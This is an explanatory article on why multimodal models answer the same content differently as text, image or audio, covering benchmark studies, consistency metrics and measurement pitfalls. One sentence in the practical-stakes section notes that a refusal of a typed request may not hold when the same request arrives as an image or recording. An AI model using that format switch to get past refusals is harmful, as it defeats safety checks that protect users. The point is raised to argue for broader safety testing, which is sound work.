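# Why multimodal models answer the same content differently as text, image or audio

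## What does it mean for a model to answer the same content differently?

A multimodal model is a language model that accepts images, audio or both in addition to text. A user can type a question, photograph it from a page or read it aloud, and the model's answers often differ even though the content is the same. Researchers call the form of an input its modality, and they call this behaviour cross-modal inconsistency or cross-modal disagreement.

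In *Omni×R* (2024), Chen, Hu and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model of that year, the same maths question as typed text, as a picture of the words and as synthesised speech. The model gave sensible working and the right answer to the text version. For the picture, it gave reasonable-looking working but a wrong answer. For the speech, it gave no working and another wrong answer. Its accuracy also varied by format on 1,400 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning. It scored 69.9% on text, 53.9% on audio and 36.3% on images.

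A small change in the input can change a model's answer. *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (2026) describes a logic puzzle to which Qwen2.5-Omni, an open model from Alibaba that takes text, images and sound, answered "Yes" when the puzzle was written and "No" when it was spoken. Playing the recording 1.2 times faster, with every word unchanged, changed the answer to "Yes".

### How text, images and sound enter the model

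A language model computes with vectors, which are long lists of numbers. For text, a tokenizer cuts the string into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up one learned vector for each, so the same string always yields the same vectors. Images and sound instead go through an encoder, a separate neural network that turns the pixels or the sound wave into a sequence of vectors. A projector, usually a small network, converts these into vectors of the size the language model accepts. The language model then processes the whole sequence, whatever its origin, and produces an answer token by token.

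The encoders are substantial models. *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (2026) lists an image encoder of 400 million parameters and an audio encoder of 460 million for Microsoft's Phi-4 Multimodal, which has 5.6 billion in total. Qwen2.5-Omni's audio encoder, adapted from the speech recogniser Whisper, has 1.55 billion. Unlike speech models that take audio directly, an older arrangement for voice uses a speech recogniser and passes only its transcript to the language model, so the sound can affect the answer only through the transcript.

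Text, images and audio all reach the same language model, but they reach it as different inputs, so the same answer isn't guaranteed. The typed word "seven" becomes one or two tokens. In an image, it becomes vectors that also depend on the font and on whatever is nearby, and in speech, it becomes vectors that also depend on the speaker and the tempo. Nothing in the architecture makes these inputs match. The language model has to learn to treat them alike during training, and most multimodal models began as language models trained on text.

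In *Lost in Translation*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) described the risk using a distinction from research on bilingual people. Some bilingual people, typically those who grew up with both languages, connect them to one shared store of meaning. Others use two separate systems and translate between them. The researchers suspected that GPT-4V, OpenAI's first widely used model for text and images, worked in the second way, though they could only infer this from its answers.

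In *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models*, Cho and Park (2026) later examined three open omni models (models that take text, images and audio through one shared language model). They gave each model the same multiple-choice items as audio and as images, and recorded the vector from which it was about to produce its answer letter. The audio and image vectors lay close together in the same region when the two answers agreed, but in different regions when the answers differed, with a median distance 1.9 to 5.3 times as large. The measurement confirms that the shared language model had not merged the two forms by the time it answered, although some separation is expected because Cho and Park drew the regions from the models' own answers. All three models place their encoders in front of the language model, so the result may not carry over to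 other designs.

### A definition and an early measurement

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Consistency in Multimodal Large Language Models*, turned the expectation of equal answers into a definition. A task instance is a pair $(d_a, q)$, where $d_a$ is a piece of data in modality $a$, say an equation as an image, and $q$ is the query, say "solve for x". A converter $K^q_{a,b}$ turns data in modality $a$ into data in modality $b$ and keeps everything needed to answer $q$. The model $M$ takes data and query and returns an answer. It is consistent between $a$ and $b$ if

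$$M(d_a, q) = M(K^q_{a,b}(d_a), q) \quad \text{for every } d_a \text{ and every } q.$$

In words, converting the data must not change the output. A model that gives the same wrong answer in both forms satisfies this condition. The condition also depends on the query. A transcript that is enough to answer "what did she order?" may not be enough to answer "was she angry?", and Zhang and colleagues name emotion in speech as a case where a suitable converter is hard to find. They also depict a consistent model as applying the same internal reasoning to both forms, but the equation requires only equal outputs. The equation treats the model as a fixed function, whereas real models often pick their words partly at random and can answer the same typed question in two ways, so experimenters turn the randomness down.

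The group tested GPT-4V on seven tasks, with 50 randomly chosen items per task, except for the table task, for which they had made only 30 tables. They put the question into the image so that the image condition contained no typed text. They also told the model to answer without reasoning steps, to keep it from converting the image into text. The last column below gives the share of items on which the model performed the same in both forms.

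| Task | Text version | Image version | Text accuracy | Image accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School-level maths | LaTeX code | Typeset formula | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.72 |
| College calculus | LaTeX code | Typeset formula | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| Logic questions | Plain text | Picture of the text | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| Reading passages | Plain text | Picture of the text | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
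| Adding up table rows and columns | LaTeX code | Typeset table | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Maths word problems | Plain text | Picture of the text | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| State machines (follow n arrows from a given colour) | List of rules | Coloured graph | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.67 |

With 50 items, the small differences mean little, since the gap on word problems is only two questions. The drop on tables is too large to dismiss this way. Zhang and colleagues checked whether the model could read the pictures by asking it to copy out their content. It correctly copied every table and 98% of the logic and reading items, but only 68% of the school-level formulas and 76% of the calculus. They concluded that the gap on tables, logic and reading came solely from the model's internal reasoning. The check doesn't fully support that conclusion, because a model that can copy a table when asked may still miss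 some of the numbers when told to answer immediately.

When the group had the model describe the image in words before answering, its accuracy on tables rose from 0.03 to 0.93, level with its accuracy on text. Its accuracy on calculus rose only from 0.28 to 0.50.

The ban on reasoning steps probably narrowed the gap between these scores. In its 2023 paper, the group scored GPT-4V at 0.96 on typed word problems from the same collection and 0.54 on pictured ones, a gap of 42 points. With steps forbidden, the scores were 0.40 and 0.36, a gap of 4 points, although the two runs may have differed in other ways. The same model can therefore show a large gap or almost none on one kind of problem, depending on how it is tested. These numbers describe only GPT-4V, which OpenAI replaced long ago, but *Same Content, Different Answers* (van Sprang, Samson and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 newer models and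 found none fully consistent.

### How same is "the same content"?

The definition depends on the converter, and some converters preserve more of the content than others. The 2023 paper split tasks into "translation invariant" ones, where the content stays the same when its form changes, and "translation variant" ones, where some of it is lost. A finer division into exact, notational and approximate sameness is more useful for judging what an experiment can show.

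**Exact sameness** means that a perfect transcription of one form would give back the other's text, as with a picture of a typed question or a synthetic voice reading it out. Because the words are identical, any change in the answer must come from how the model took in or used that form. Experimenters still have to choose how to present the words. Chen and colleagues raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's score on pictured questions from 36.3% to 43.6% by setting out the answer options more clearly, and they had to rewrite equations as speakable words before the synthesiser could read them.

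Real speech matches a typed question less closely than synthetic speech does, because people phrase questions differently aloud. *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (2026) isolated the effect of wording by giving models each question in writing, worded as a person would casually say it. Accuracy fell reliably in 21 of 30 model-benchmark pairs and rose reliably in one. A comparison of typed questions with spontaneous speech therefore mixes the effects of wording and sound.

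**Notational sameness** holds when two established notations encode the same facts. *SEAM* (2025) pairs a chess diagram with a FEN string (a one-line code for the position), a drawing of a molecule with its SMILES string, staff notation with the text-based ABC notation, and a drawn graph with its adjacency matrix. The argument for treating such pairs as the same content is that experts can move between the two forms without losing anything. But models may have had more training on one notation than the other, and the notations require different work. *IsoBench* (2024), for example, gives chess in three text notations as well as a picture. One of them, PGN, records the moves of the game, so a model has to replay the game to know where the pieces stand, while FEN gives the position directly. Two text versions could therefore produce different answers without any image being involved. When a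 diagram and a string lead to different answers, one may conclude that the model depends on the representation, but attributing the difference to the image itself would take a further comparison. Four of the seven GPT-4V tasks fall into this category, including the table task with its very large drop.

A picture can only approximately match the content of a word. In *TokenSwap*, Hua, Bishop and colleagues (2026) replaced some of the words in written exam questions with generated pictures. In one question, pictures replace "cards", "aces" and "gas tank", and 11 of 42 models answered the typed version correctly but the pictured version wrongly. Hua and colleagues acknowledge that perfect equivalence is impossible, because a word is abstract and a picture shows one particular thing. They instead require the meaning to be recoverable, keeping an item only if a reference model still answered it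 correctly when captions replaced the pictures. In a check on 213 pictures, two people identified the intended concept 92.0% and 89.2% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A model may therefore fail a single item because the picture is unclear. A large average drop in accuracy over many items is still informative, but it combines errors in recognizing objects with errors in later steps.

Benchmarks do not always note these differences. *XModBench* (2025), which covers text, images and audio, claims that the versions of each of its 10,220 items are identical in meaning. When the image shows a scene without writing, "identical" can only mean that the versions match closely enough for the question.

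### Conflicting inputs, and two meanings of "modality gap"

Disagreement between matched inputs is different from a contradiction between sources in a single prompt. In *Senses Wide Shut* (2026), for instance, the text of a question may contain a false detail about a video, and the model should pick the option stating that the visual or the audio detail is incorrect. Such a test shows whether the model detects the contradiction and which source it follows. With matched inputs, the model gets each version in a separate run, and every version supports the same answer. A model could favour text over images whenever they contradict each other and still answer identically when it gets either alone.

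*Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) studies the two problems together by giving models conflicting evidence and varying the form of that evidence. The models could transcribe passages shown as images almost completely, but they used them differently from the same passages in plain text.

The term "modality gap" is confusing because it has two meanings. It first became common as a name for a separation between vectors. *Mind the Gap* (2022) examined CLIP, a model whose image encoder and text encoder learn to place a picture and its caption near each other in one space, and found that the image vectors and text vectors still occupy two completely separate regions. In work on multimodal language models, the term means a difference in scores. Hua and colleagues define it as performance on text minus performance on the version with images, and Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reading,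 Not Thinking*, use it for the drop in performance when text is presented as an image. "Representation gap" is a clearer name for the first meaning, and "accuracy gap" for the second.

Neither gap can be used as a measure of the other. *Mind the Gap* found that widening the representation gap in CLIP sometimes improved its results, and *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (2026) sums up recent work as finding at most a weak effect on performance. van Sprang and colleagues cite studies with contrary findings, and in their own data, models with more similar vectors for matched inputs also answered more consistently. Part of the difficulty is that studies measure the representation gap in different ways. According to *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (2026), some measure the distance between the centres of the two clouds of vectors, while others measure how well the clouds can be told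 apart, which also depends on their shapes.

The accuracy gap does not measure disagreement. On the state machines, GPT-4V lost only 6 points between text and image, but it performed differently on a third of the items, because some went from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. The gap can also be negative. Sun and colleagues found that most of the models they tested did better on page images of scientific papers than on the extracted text.

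### Why it matters in practice

Many standard tests of knowledge and reasoning are written as text, but developers also deploy the same models to handle photos, screenshots and speech. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 69.9% on typed questions, but that score would have badly misled anyone who planned to send it pictures of questions. Likewise, a model that refuses a typed request may not refuse the same request in a picture or recording, so safety tests need to cover each format separately.

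Developers may also change the form of an input to save computation. Van Sprang and colleagues discuss DeepSeek-OCR, a system that does this by storing text as images. It packs ten text tokens into one visual token and still reads 97% of the text correctly. However, a model can read the text accurately and still answer differently, so a developer who adopts such a scheme can no longer rely on tests run with ordinary text.

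The stakes are similar for voice. *Can Omni-modal LLMs Understand Spoken Intentions?* (2026) tested 30 configurations of omni models on recordings with sound and video. Adding the spoken request as text improved 27 of them, which is partly to be expected because the text also tells the model which utterance is the request. Replacing the audio with a transcript of all the speech improved 21, even though a transcript leaves out intonation, background sound and the speaker's identity.

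## How is agreement between input forms measured?

To compare a model's answers across forms, a researcher records the model's answer to each question in each form and whether it was right. Let $f(q,m)$ be the answer to question $q$ in form $m$, and let $C(q,m)$ be 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let $N$ be the number of questions and $M$ the set of forms. Four measures summarize these results.

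The **accuracy gap** is the difference between two ordinary test scores:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_q C(q,\text{text}) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_q C(q,\text{image}).$$

For speech, audio takes the place of the image. The other three measures come from van Sprang and colleagues, whose REST benchmark presents each question as text, as an image, and in a mixed version that is part image and part text. The **Render-Equivalence Rate** (RER) is the share of questions that get the same answer in every form:

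$$\text{RER} = \frac{|\{q : f(q,m) \text{ is the same for all } m \in M\}|}{N}.$$

When there are only two input forms, this measure matches the consistency score that Zhang and colleagues defined earlier for GPT-4V. It is the only one of the four measures that needs no answer key.

**Max Modal Coverage** (MMC) is the share of questions that the model solves in at least one form, and the **Cross-Modality Failure Rate** (CFR) is the share of those questions that it does not solve in all forms:

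$$\text{MMC} = \frac{|\{q : \sum_m C(q,m) \ge 1\}|}{N}, \qquad \text{CFR} = \frac{|\{q : 1 \le \sum_m C(q,m) < |M|\}|}{|\{q : \sum_m C(q,m) \ge 1\}|}.$$

CFR leaves out questions that the model fails in every form, because van Sprang and colleagues see those failures as a sign of inability rather than inconsistency. MMC is the score a model would get if someone always picked a form in which it answers correctly, where one exists. Picking forms this way requires already knowing the answers.

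### A worked example

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, once as text and once as images, with these results:

| | Right as image | Wrong as image |
|---|---|---|
| **Right as text** | 70 | 15 |
| **Wrong as text** | 5 | 10 (4 with the same wrong answer) |

The model's accuracy is 85% on text and 75% on images, a gap of 10 points. It gives the same answer in both forms to 74 of the 100 questions (70 right and 4 wrong), so RER is 74%. It solves 90 questions in at least one form, so MMC is 90%. It fails 20 of those 90 in the other form, so CFR is 22%.

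Although the gap is 10 points, 26 answers changed. The gap is $(15-5)/100$, so the five questions that the model solved only as images cancel five of the 15 that it solved only as text. The gap also excludes the six questions to which the model gave two different wrong answers.

Even more answers can change when the accuracies are equal. If the model had solved 60 questions in both forms, 20 only as text and 20 only as images, it would have scored 80% in each form, with a gap of zero, but 40 answers would have changed. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model, showed a similar pattern on the MMLU questions in REST. Its three accuracies were between 71.8% and 72.9%, but its CFR was 25%. With accuracies of 85% and 75%, as in the worked example, agreement could be anywhere from 60% to 90%.

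"Agreement" has several meanings. In the table, the model gives the same *answer* 74% of the time, has the same *outcome* (right both times or wrong both times) 80% of the time, and is *right in both forms* 70% of the time. Zhang and colleagues define consistency as giving the same answer, but their result for tables looks more like a count of equal outcomes. GPT-4V solved 28 of the 30 tables as text and one as an image, and its consistency was 3 in 30. Counting equal answers would give 3 only if the model gave the same wrong sum in both forms for both tables it had failed as text.

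### Agreement and guessing

A model that guesses will often give different answers to the same question in different forms, even if the form has no effect on it. With four options, the second and third guesses each have a 1 in 4 chance of matching the first, so all three agree 1 time in 16 and the model's RER would be about 6%. Its CFR would be 97%, because guesses are rarely right three times in a row. Its MMC would be 58%, because the chance that at least one of three guesses is right is $1-(3/4)^3$. A low RER or a high MMC on a hard multiple-choice test may therefore result from guessing. van Sprang and colleagues illustrate coverage with open-ended maths problems, which a model cannot solve by guessing.

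Real models don't guess evenly. DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny, a small open model, scored between 25% and 30% on MMLU in each form, close to the 25% expected from guessing. But its RER was only 2.3%, well below the 6% expected from even guessing. It may have favoured different answer letters in different forms, or often failed to give a readable answer. A model that always picked "A" would have an RER of 100% without knowing any of the answers.

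Measured agreement also depends on how many forms are compared. If a model gives its usual answer 97% of the time in each form, independently, it will give that answer in all of three forms for 91% of questions, but in all of eleven forms for only 72%. REST+, a harder companion to REST, compares one text version of a question with ten images of it, so its RER is not comparable with REST's, which covers three forms.

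Two systems that are nearly always right must agree often. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of visual grouping, gives the example of two observers who are each right 95% of the time. Even if their errors are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on 90.5% of items.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, describe a correction called error consistency. They compare pairs of models, but the formula also works for one model in two forms. If the accuracies are $a$ and $b$, the share of equal outcomes expected by chance is

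$$c_{\text{exp}} = ab + (1-a)(1-b),$$

and error consistency is the observed excess over chance, divided by the largest possible excess:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

In the worked example, $c_{\text{obs}}$ is 0.80 and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.675, so $\kappa$ is 0.38. This version of $\kappa$ treats two different wrong answers as agreement. Goel and colleagues propose a variant, CAPA, that counts only identical answers as agreement and assumes that chance errors spread evenly over the wrong options. With four options, the observed agreement becomes 0.74, the chance agreement 0.65, and the corrected score 0.26. CAPA can also use the probabilities a model assigns to each option, so a shift from 95% to 60% confidence in the same answer would affect the score.

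Researchers could measure agreement among more than two input forms with Fleiss' kappa, a statistic for agreement among several human annotators. *Linguistic Generalizability of Test-Time Scaling in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) applies it to languages, treating each language version of a problem as one annotator. Image, text and audio versions could be treated the same way.

Even a chance-corrected score such as $\kappa$ can be positive when a model handles the two forms differently. Some questions are harder than others in any form, so even two unrelated systems tend to fail on the same ones.

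### Agreement on wrong answers

On *BLEnD-Vis* (2025), a test of cultural knowledge, models gave matching answers to the text and picture versions of a question 62.5% of the time on average, but both answers were right only 42.2% of the time. About a third of the matching answers were therefore wrong. In a more extreme case, DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny had an RER of 20.3% on REST's open-ended maths problems, although it solved only 0.7% of them as images. One possible cause is that the model gave the same wrong number for different forms of a problem. Another is that the scoring program counted replies it couldn't read as matching answers.

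Training can raise agreement while lowering accuracy. In *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) drew charts from the same data in eight styles, so that the right answer stayed the same while the picture changed. They then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on its own most common answer to each question, without an answer key. In all five training runs, agreement rose on chart types left out of training, while the accuracy of the majority answer on those charts fell by 10 to 27 points. The experiment covers only one model and one kind of synthetic image, but it shows that agreement is a poor target on its own.

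Khanbayov and Kurban also worked out when agreement is good evidence of a right answer. Suppose that, on a given question, no single wrong answer takes more than $1/L$ of the model's errors. A wrong answer can then never reach more than $1/L$ of all the answers, so any answer with a larger share must be right. If errors always split evenly between two options, for instance, $L$ is 2 and any majority above half is right. But on questions where the most common answer was wrong, the median $L$ was only 1.33 to 1.50, depending on the model. Even a two-thirds majority is no guarantee at those values. (Their paper also uses the abbreviation "RER", but for accuracy averaged over drawing styles.)

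### Changes that have nothing to do with the form

A model can give different answers to the same input, even at a temperature of zero, the setting with the least randomness. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) repeated identical prompts to models that were grading other models' answers. At temperature zero, GPT-4o-mini changed its verdict 2.8% of the time and GPT-4.1-mini 7.9%. The likely causes are rounding differences and the way the provider's servers group requests.

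A comparison between forms therefore needs a rerun baseline. Let $P(a)$ be the probability that the model gives answer $a$ to the text version of a question, and $Q(a)$ the same for the image version. Two independent text runs disagree with probability $1-\sum_a P(a)^2$, two image runs with probability $1-\sum_a Q(a)^2$, and a text run and an image run with probability $1-\sum_a P(a)Q(a)$. If $D$ stands for these three rates of disagreement,

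$$D_{\text{text,image}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(D_{\text{text,text}} + D_{\text{image,image}}\right) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a \left(P(a)-Q(a)\right)^2.$$

The right-hand side is zero exactly when the model has the same answer probabilities in both forms. In the worked example, text and image answers differ on 26% of questions. If answers differed between reruns on 6% of questions for text and 10% for images, subtracting the average of 8% would leave 18 percentage points as the effect of the change in form. Both forms need to be rerun because answers to images may be less stable than answers to text.

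The reruns have to use the same settings as the main test. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026), which repeatedly fed models' output back to them, found a floor of about 35% at a temperature of 0.8 and warns against applying that figure to other temperatures or formats. Several reruns are also needed to learn how large the floor can get, because a single rerun is a weak baseline. *Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable* (2026), a study of web agents, notes that comparing an effect of 2.2 points with a measured floor of 2.23 means comparing one random draw with another.

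Rerunning a model on the same input cannot show whether it is sensitive to images in particular or to any change in presentation. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in research on bias. Swapping the patient's gender in 919 medical questions changed 14.9% of the model's answers, while paraphrasing a sentence changed 14.1%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Without the paraphrases for comparison, the 14.9% would have looked like sensitivity to gender.

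For pictured questions, the equivalent baseline is how often answers differ between two pictures of the same content. Khanbayov and Kurban's charts suggest that this rate can be high. For 59% to 73% of questions, depending on the model, at least one of the eight drawings led to a different answer. Plotting software was the largest single influence, with answers disagreeing 10.2 percentage points more often when two charts came from different software than when they came from the same software. If a model's answers differ as much between two pictures as between text and a picture, there is little reason to attribute the difference to the switch from text to image.

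### Prompts, output limits and answer parsing

The instructions around a question usually have to change with its form. A text prompt contains the question, while an image prompt contains an instruction to solve what is in the picture. This difference in wording alone may affect answers. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested models on calling software tools and found that rewording the prompt without changing the request shifted scores far more than a rerun did. For Llama 3.1 8B, the typical spread in scores was about 58 times as large across rewordings as across reruns.

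A badly matched prompt can make a model look completely unable to do a task. Van Sprang and colleagues also tested the text-compression system DeepSeek-OCR. It transcribed none of their images fully correctly with their own OCR prompt, but it transcribed every equation puzzle perfectly with the prompt its developers prescribe. It scored zero on all the reasoning questions because it did not follow the instructions.

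Researchers also limit the length of replies and use a program to extract the final answer. In REST, a reply that doesn't follow a set format counts as wrong. The limit is 1,024 tokens, except on the equation puzzles, where van Sprang and colleagues doubled it because some replies needed more room. Both choices can affect one form more than another. Sun and colleagues sorted 4,195 wrong answers by cause and found that format errors made up 5.9% of errors on text and 8.0% on images. On HumanEval, a programming test, 36.3% of errors were incomplete responses. Some of these failures are real changes in the model's behaviour, but they are different from reaching another conclusion. Counting unreadable and cut-off replies separately for each form would distinguish these failures from changed answers.

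### Filtering out misread images

A model may answer a question differently when it is shown as an image because it misread a word. To exclude such cases, van Sprang and colleagues ask the model to transcribe each image in a separate run, and keep an item only if every letter and digit is correct. This check ignores punctuation, so a misread minus sign could have passed, but they report that including mathematical symbols did not change the consistency scores.

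In REST, the filter raised no model's RER by more than 1.6 points, partly because the images were already easy to read. They showed large black text on white, and the researchers excluded questions that were longer than 800 characters or contained LaTeX. The result therefore doesn't cover long documents or typeset formulas, where misreading is more likely.

The filter also gives each model its own set of questions. On MMLU, it kept 98.5% of the questions for GPT-5-mini but only 73.4% for Gemma-3 4B, a small open model from Google. The questions it removed for Gemma may well be harder than the rest. It would be fairer to score all models on the questions they all transcribed correctly.

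With REST+, leaving out misread images may also raise RER by leaving fewer versions of some questions to compare, which makes full agreement easier to reach. Claude Haiku 4.5's RER rises from 45.8% to 65.7% with this filter, and part of the rise could come from that effect alone. Accuracy on the text versions is the same before and after filtering for all 15 models, which suggests that the filter removed individual images rather than whole questions.

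As with GPT-4V's tables, a model can transcribe an input correctly and still misread it while solving the problem. A photograph may contain nothing to transcribe. When van Sprang and colleagues tested chess positions as photographs, they asked the model about the state of the board instead. For someone who sends a model real screenshots, the unfiltered score is the relevant one because it includes the effect of misreadings, which they will also encounter.

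### What a comparison should report

For two forms, five counts are enough to calculate all four measures: right in both, right only as text, right only as an image or recording, the same wrong answer in both, and different wrong answers. A trustworthy comparison should publish these counts and add at least the following:

- How often answers change on reruns within each form, at the same settings and over several runs.
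- The exact prompts and output limits, with the number of unreadable and cut-off replies in each form and how the scoring treats them.
- Results with and without the transcription filter, and how many items or pictures it removed.
- The number of answer options and of forms, with a chance-corrected score if the test is multiple choice.
- A margin of error for agreement, and a paired test for the accuracy gap. McNemar's test, which Khanbayov and Kurban use, looks only at questions that the model solved in one form but not the other. In the worked example these split 15 to 5, and a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time. The 74% agreement has a margin of roughly 9 points either way.

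## How often do answers change when text is shown as a picture?

REST and its harder companion REST+ measure how often models change their answers when text is shown as an image. Van Sprang and colleagues tested 15 models and presented the results at the 2026 computer-vision conference CVPR. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, the most consistent model, gave the same answer in every form to 90.7% of the questions it had transcribed correctly, while DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny, the least consistent, did so for 6.6%.

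### What the models had to answer

Three of REST's four question sets are existing tests: MMLU, ARC (multiple-choice school science) and GSM-Symbolic (grade-school maths word problems built from templates). Van Sprang and colleagues generated the fourth, SoEBench, so that no model could have seen it in training. It has 150 puzzles, each a system of equations in which three, four or five letters stand for whole numbers from 1 to 9. One equation might be 2A + B = 15, and the model might have to work out 3B − A + 2C. The puzzles contain only digits, the letters A to E and basic operators, so they are easy to read.

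In the mixed version of a multiple-choice question, the question is an image and the options are text. In the mixed version of a maths problem, the image contains the facts or clue equations and the text contains the final question. Van Sprang and colleagues prompted every model to think step by step, but switched off or minimized the extra reasoning that GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite can do before they reply.

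### Agreement across the three forms

The table gives each model's agreement (RER) on each of the four question sets, its average agreement, and its average failure rate (CFR). All figures are percentages and cover only questions the model transcribed correctly.

| Model | MMLU | ARC | GSM-Symbolic | SoEBench | Average RER | Average CFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 85.8 | 93.3 | 91.9 | 91.9 | 90.7 | 8.7 |
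| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5 | 92.2 | 92.6 | 92.0 | 90.3 | 8.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 83.3 | 92.9 | 93.4 | 69.1 | 84.7 | 13.6 |
| InternVL3 14B | 81.7 | 93.8 | 87.5 | 50.7 | 78.4 | 19.6 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 69.8 | 87.7 | 82.4 | 63.3 | 75.8 | 21.3 |
| Mistral-Small | 75.8 | 88.8 | 88.5 | 41.3 | 73.6 | 23.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 74.5 | 89.1 | 82.4 | 39.3 | 71.3 | 26.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 73.8 | 86.2 | 73.8 | 24.7 | 64.6 | 31.7 |
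| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 74.9 | 87.6 | 41.4 | 13.3 | 54.3 | 40.3 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 53.3 | 65.0 | 55.4 | 41.9 | 53.9 | 42.3 |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Small | 42.6 | 57.8 | 42.7 | 0.7 | 35.9 | 60.9 |
| InternVL3 2B | 46.1 | 62.0 | 19.0 | 4.7 | 32.9 | 63.7 |
| Phi-3.5 | 21.5 | 28.4 | 27.7 | 0.0 | 19.4 | 79.3 |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 8.8 | 12.1 | 37.5 | 1.3 | 14.9 | 82.3 |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny | 2.3 | 4.0 | 20.3 | 0.0 | 6.6 | 98.0 |

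The average gives SoEBench's 150 equation puzzles the same weight as MMLU's roughly 11,000 questions. Those puzzles account for almost all of the six-point lead, approximately, that GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 have over Qwen2.5-VL-32B, an open model. On the other three sets, all three models average about 90%.

Some low agreement scores reflect low ability. Phi-3.5 solved only 1.3% of the SoEBench puzzles as text, and a model that can't solve a puzzle will rarely give the same wrong number three times. So its 0% agreement there is weak evidence of how it handles images.

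Phi-4's results are harder to explain this way. On GSM-Symbolic, it solved 85.9% of the problems in at least one form but only 36.7% in all three, so for about half of them, whether it succeeded depended on the form. On MMLU, it was right 47.0% of the time on text, 44.2% on the mixed version and 31.4% on images. If its successes in the three forms had been unrelated, it would have solved 79.7% of the questions in at least one form. It actually solved 80.1%, so a correct answer to a typed question would have been almost no help in predicting whether Phi-4 could answer the same question as a picture.

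These figures probably overstate how often answers change between text and images alone, because the mixed version can be the one that gets a different answer. Agreement between text and images must be at least as high as agreement among all three. Mistral-Small, for example, scored 84.1% on MMLU as text, 82.5% as images and 78.9% in the mixed version. REST also has only one typed version of each question and no reruns, so some of these answers might have changed after a slight rewording of the text.

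### Why the transcription filter changes so little

The filter barely changed the REST scores, partly because there was little to remove: 11 of the 15 models transcribed at least 94% of the questions perfectly.

Agreement also barely changed where the filter removed many questions. Gemma-3 4B made at least one mistake in 27% of its MMLU transcriptions, and its agreement on MMLU was 53.3% with the filter and 53.6% without it. InternVL3 2B failed 23% of the GSM-Symbolic transcriptions, and its agreement was 19.0% with the filter and 18.7% without it. The misread questions must therefore have had about the same agreement rate as the rest. Gemma-3 4B averaged fewer than four character errors per 100 characters over all its MMLU images, and many single-character errors probably don't affect anything the answer depends on.

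For short questions in large, clean print, then, misreading that shows up in a transcription explains very little of the disagreement.

### Do models "inherently perform better" with text?

Van Sprang and colleagues found that most models were more accurate on text than on images. They considered whether the models had seen typed versions of these well-known tests during training, or whether text works better as an input. SoEBench used new puzzles to help separate these explanations. From its results, the researchers concluded that earlier exposure to the tests and misreading were not the main causes, and that models "inherently perform better through the text modality".

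The SoEBench scores only weakly support this claim. Six of the 15 models did better on images than on text: InternVL3 2B, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Phi-4, Mistral-Small, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Claude Haiku 4.5. When the published scores are averaged over all 15 models, the text advantage is smaller than on the other sets.

| Question set | Average accuracy gap (points) | Models more accurate on images |
|---|---|---|
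| GSM-Symbolic | 7.5 | 3 |
| MMLU | 6.1 | 3 |
| ARC | 5.4 | 3 |
| SoEBench | 1.0 | 6 |

On SoEBench, text and image scores differ by only one or two puzzles for seven models, including three of the six that did better on images. Other differences are large and go in both directions. InternVL3 2B solved 33.3% of the puzzles as images and 14.0% as text, while Gemma-3 4B solved 57.4% as images and 75.2% as text. Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which had no text advantage on MMLU or ARC, scored 12 points lower when the equations were shown as images. InternVL3 2B strongly affects the average gap, which would be 2.5 points without it.

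The averages for the older tests also depend heavily on a few models. On ARC, Phi-3.5 lost 35 points and Phi-4 lost 25, while the average gap for the other 13 models was only 1.6 points. Van Sprang and colleagues ran a significance test on the pooled answers and found a clear advantage for text ($t = 17.7$), but MMLU supplied far more of those answers than SoEBench did.

Training on the typed tests may have inflated the text scores, which would explain why the gap is smaller on unseen puzzles. The smaller gap isn't proof of this, because SoEBench's puzzles also contain hardly any prose, and models could write replies twice as long. GSM-Symbolic fits the contamination explanation less well, because it has the largest gap even though its templates vary the names and numbers of older problems. New questions in the style of MMLU would be a better test.

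The evidence supports a narrower claim. Most of these models scored higher on text in three familiar tests, and a few scored much higher. On new puzzles, text had no general advantage, but individual models still did much better in one form than in the other. Models often changed their answers between forms even when their accuracy was similar. Qwen2.5-VL-7B solved 48.0% of the puzzles as text and 48.7% as images, but gave the same answer in all three forms for only 24.7% of them.

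### Ten pictures of the same question

REST+ tests whether a picture's appearance affects the answer. It shows each of 1,085 MMLU questions as ten different pictures. Nine cover every combination of three fonts (DejaVu Sans, Courier New and a cursive font) and three resolutions (50, 100 and 200 dots per inch, or DPI). The tenth uses coloured text. Van Sprang and colleagues checked by eye that the text was legible at 50 DPI.

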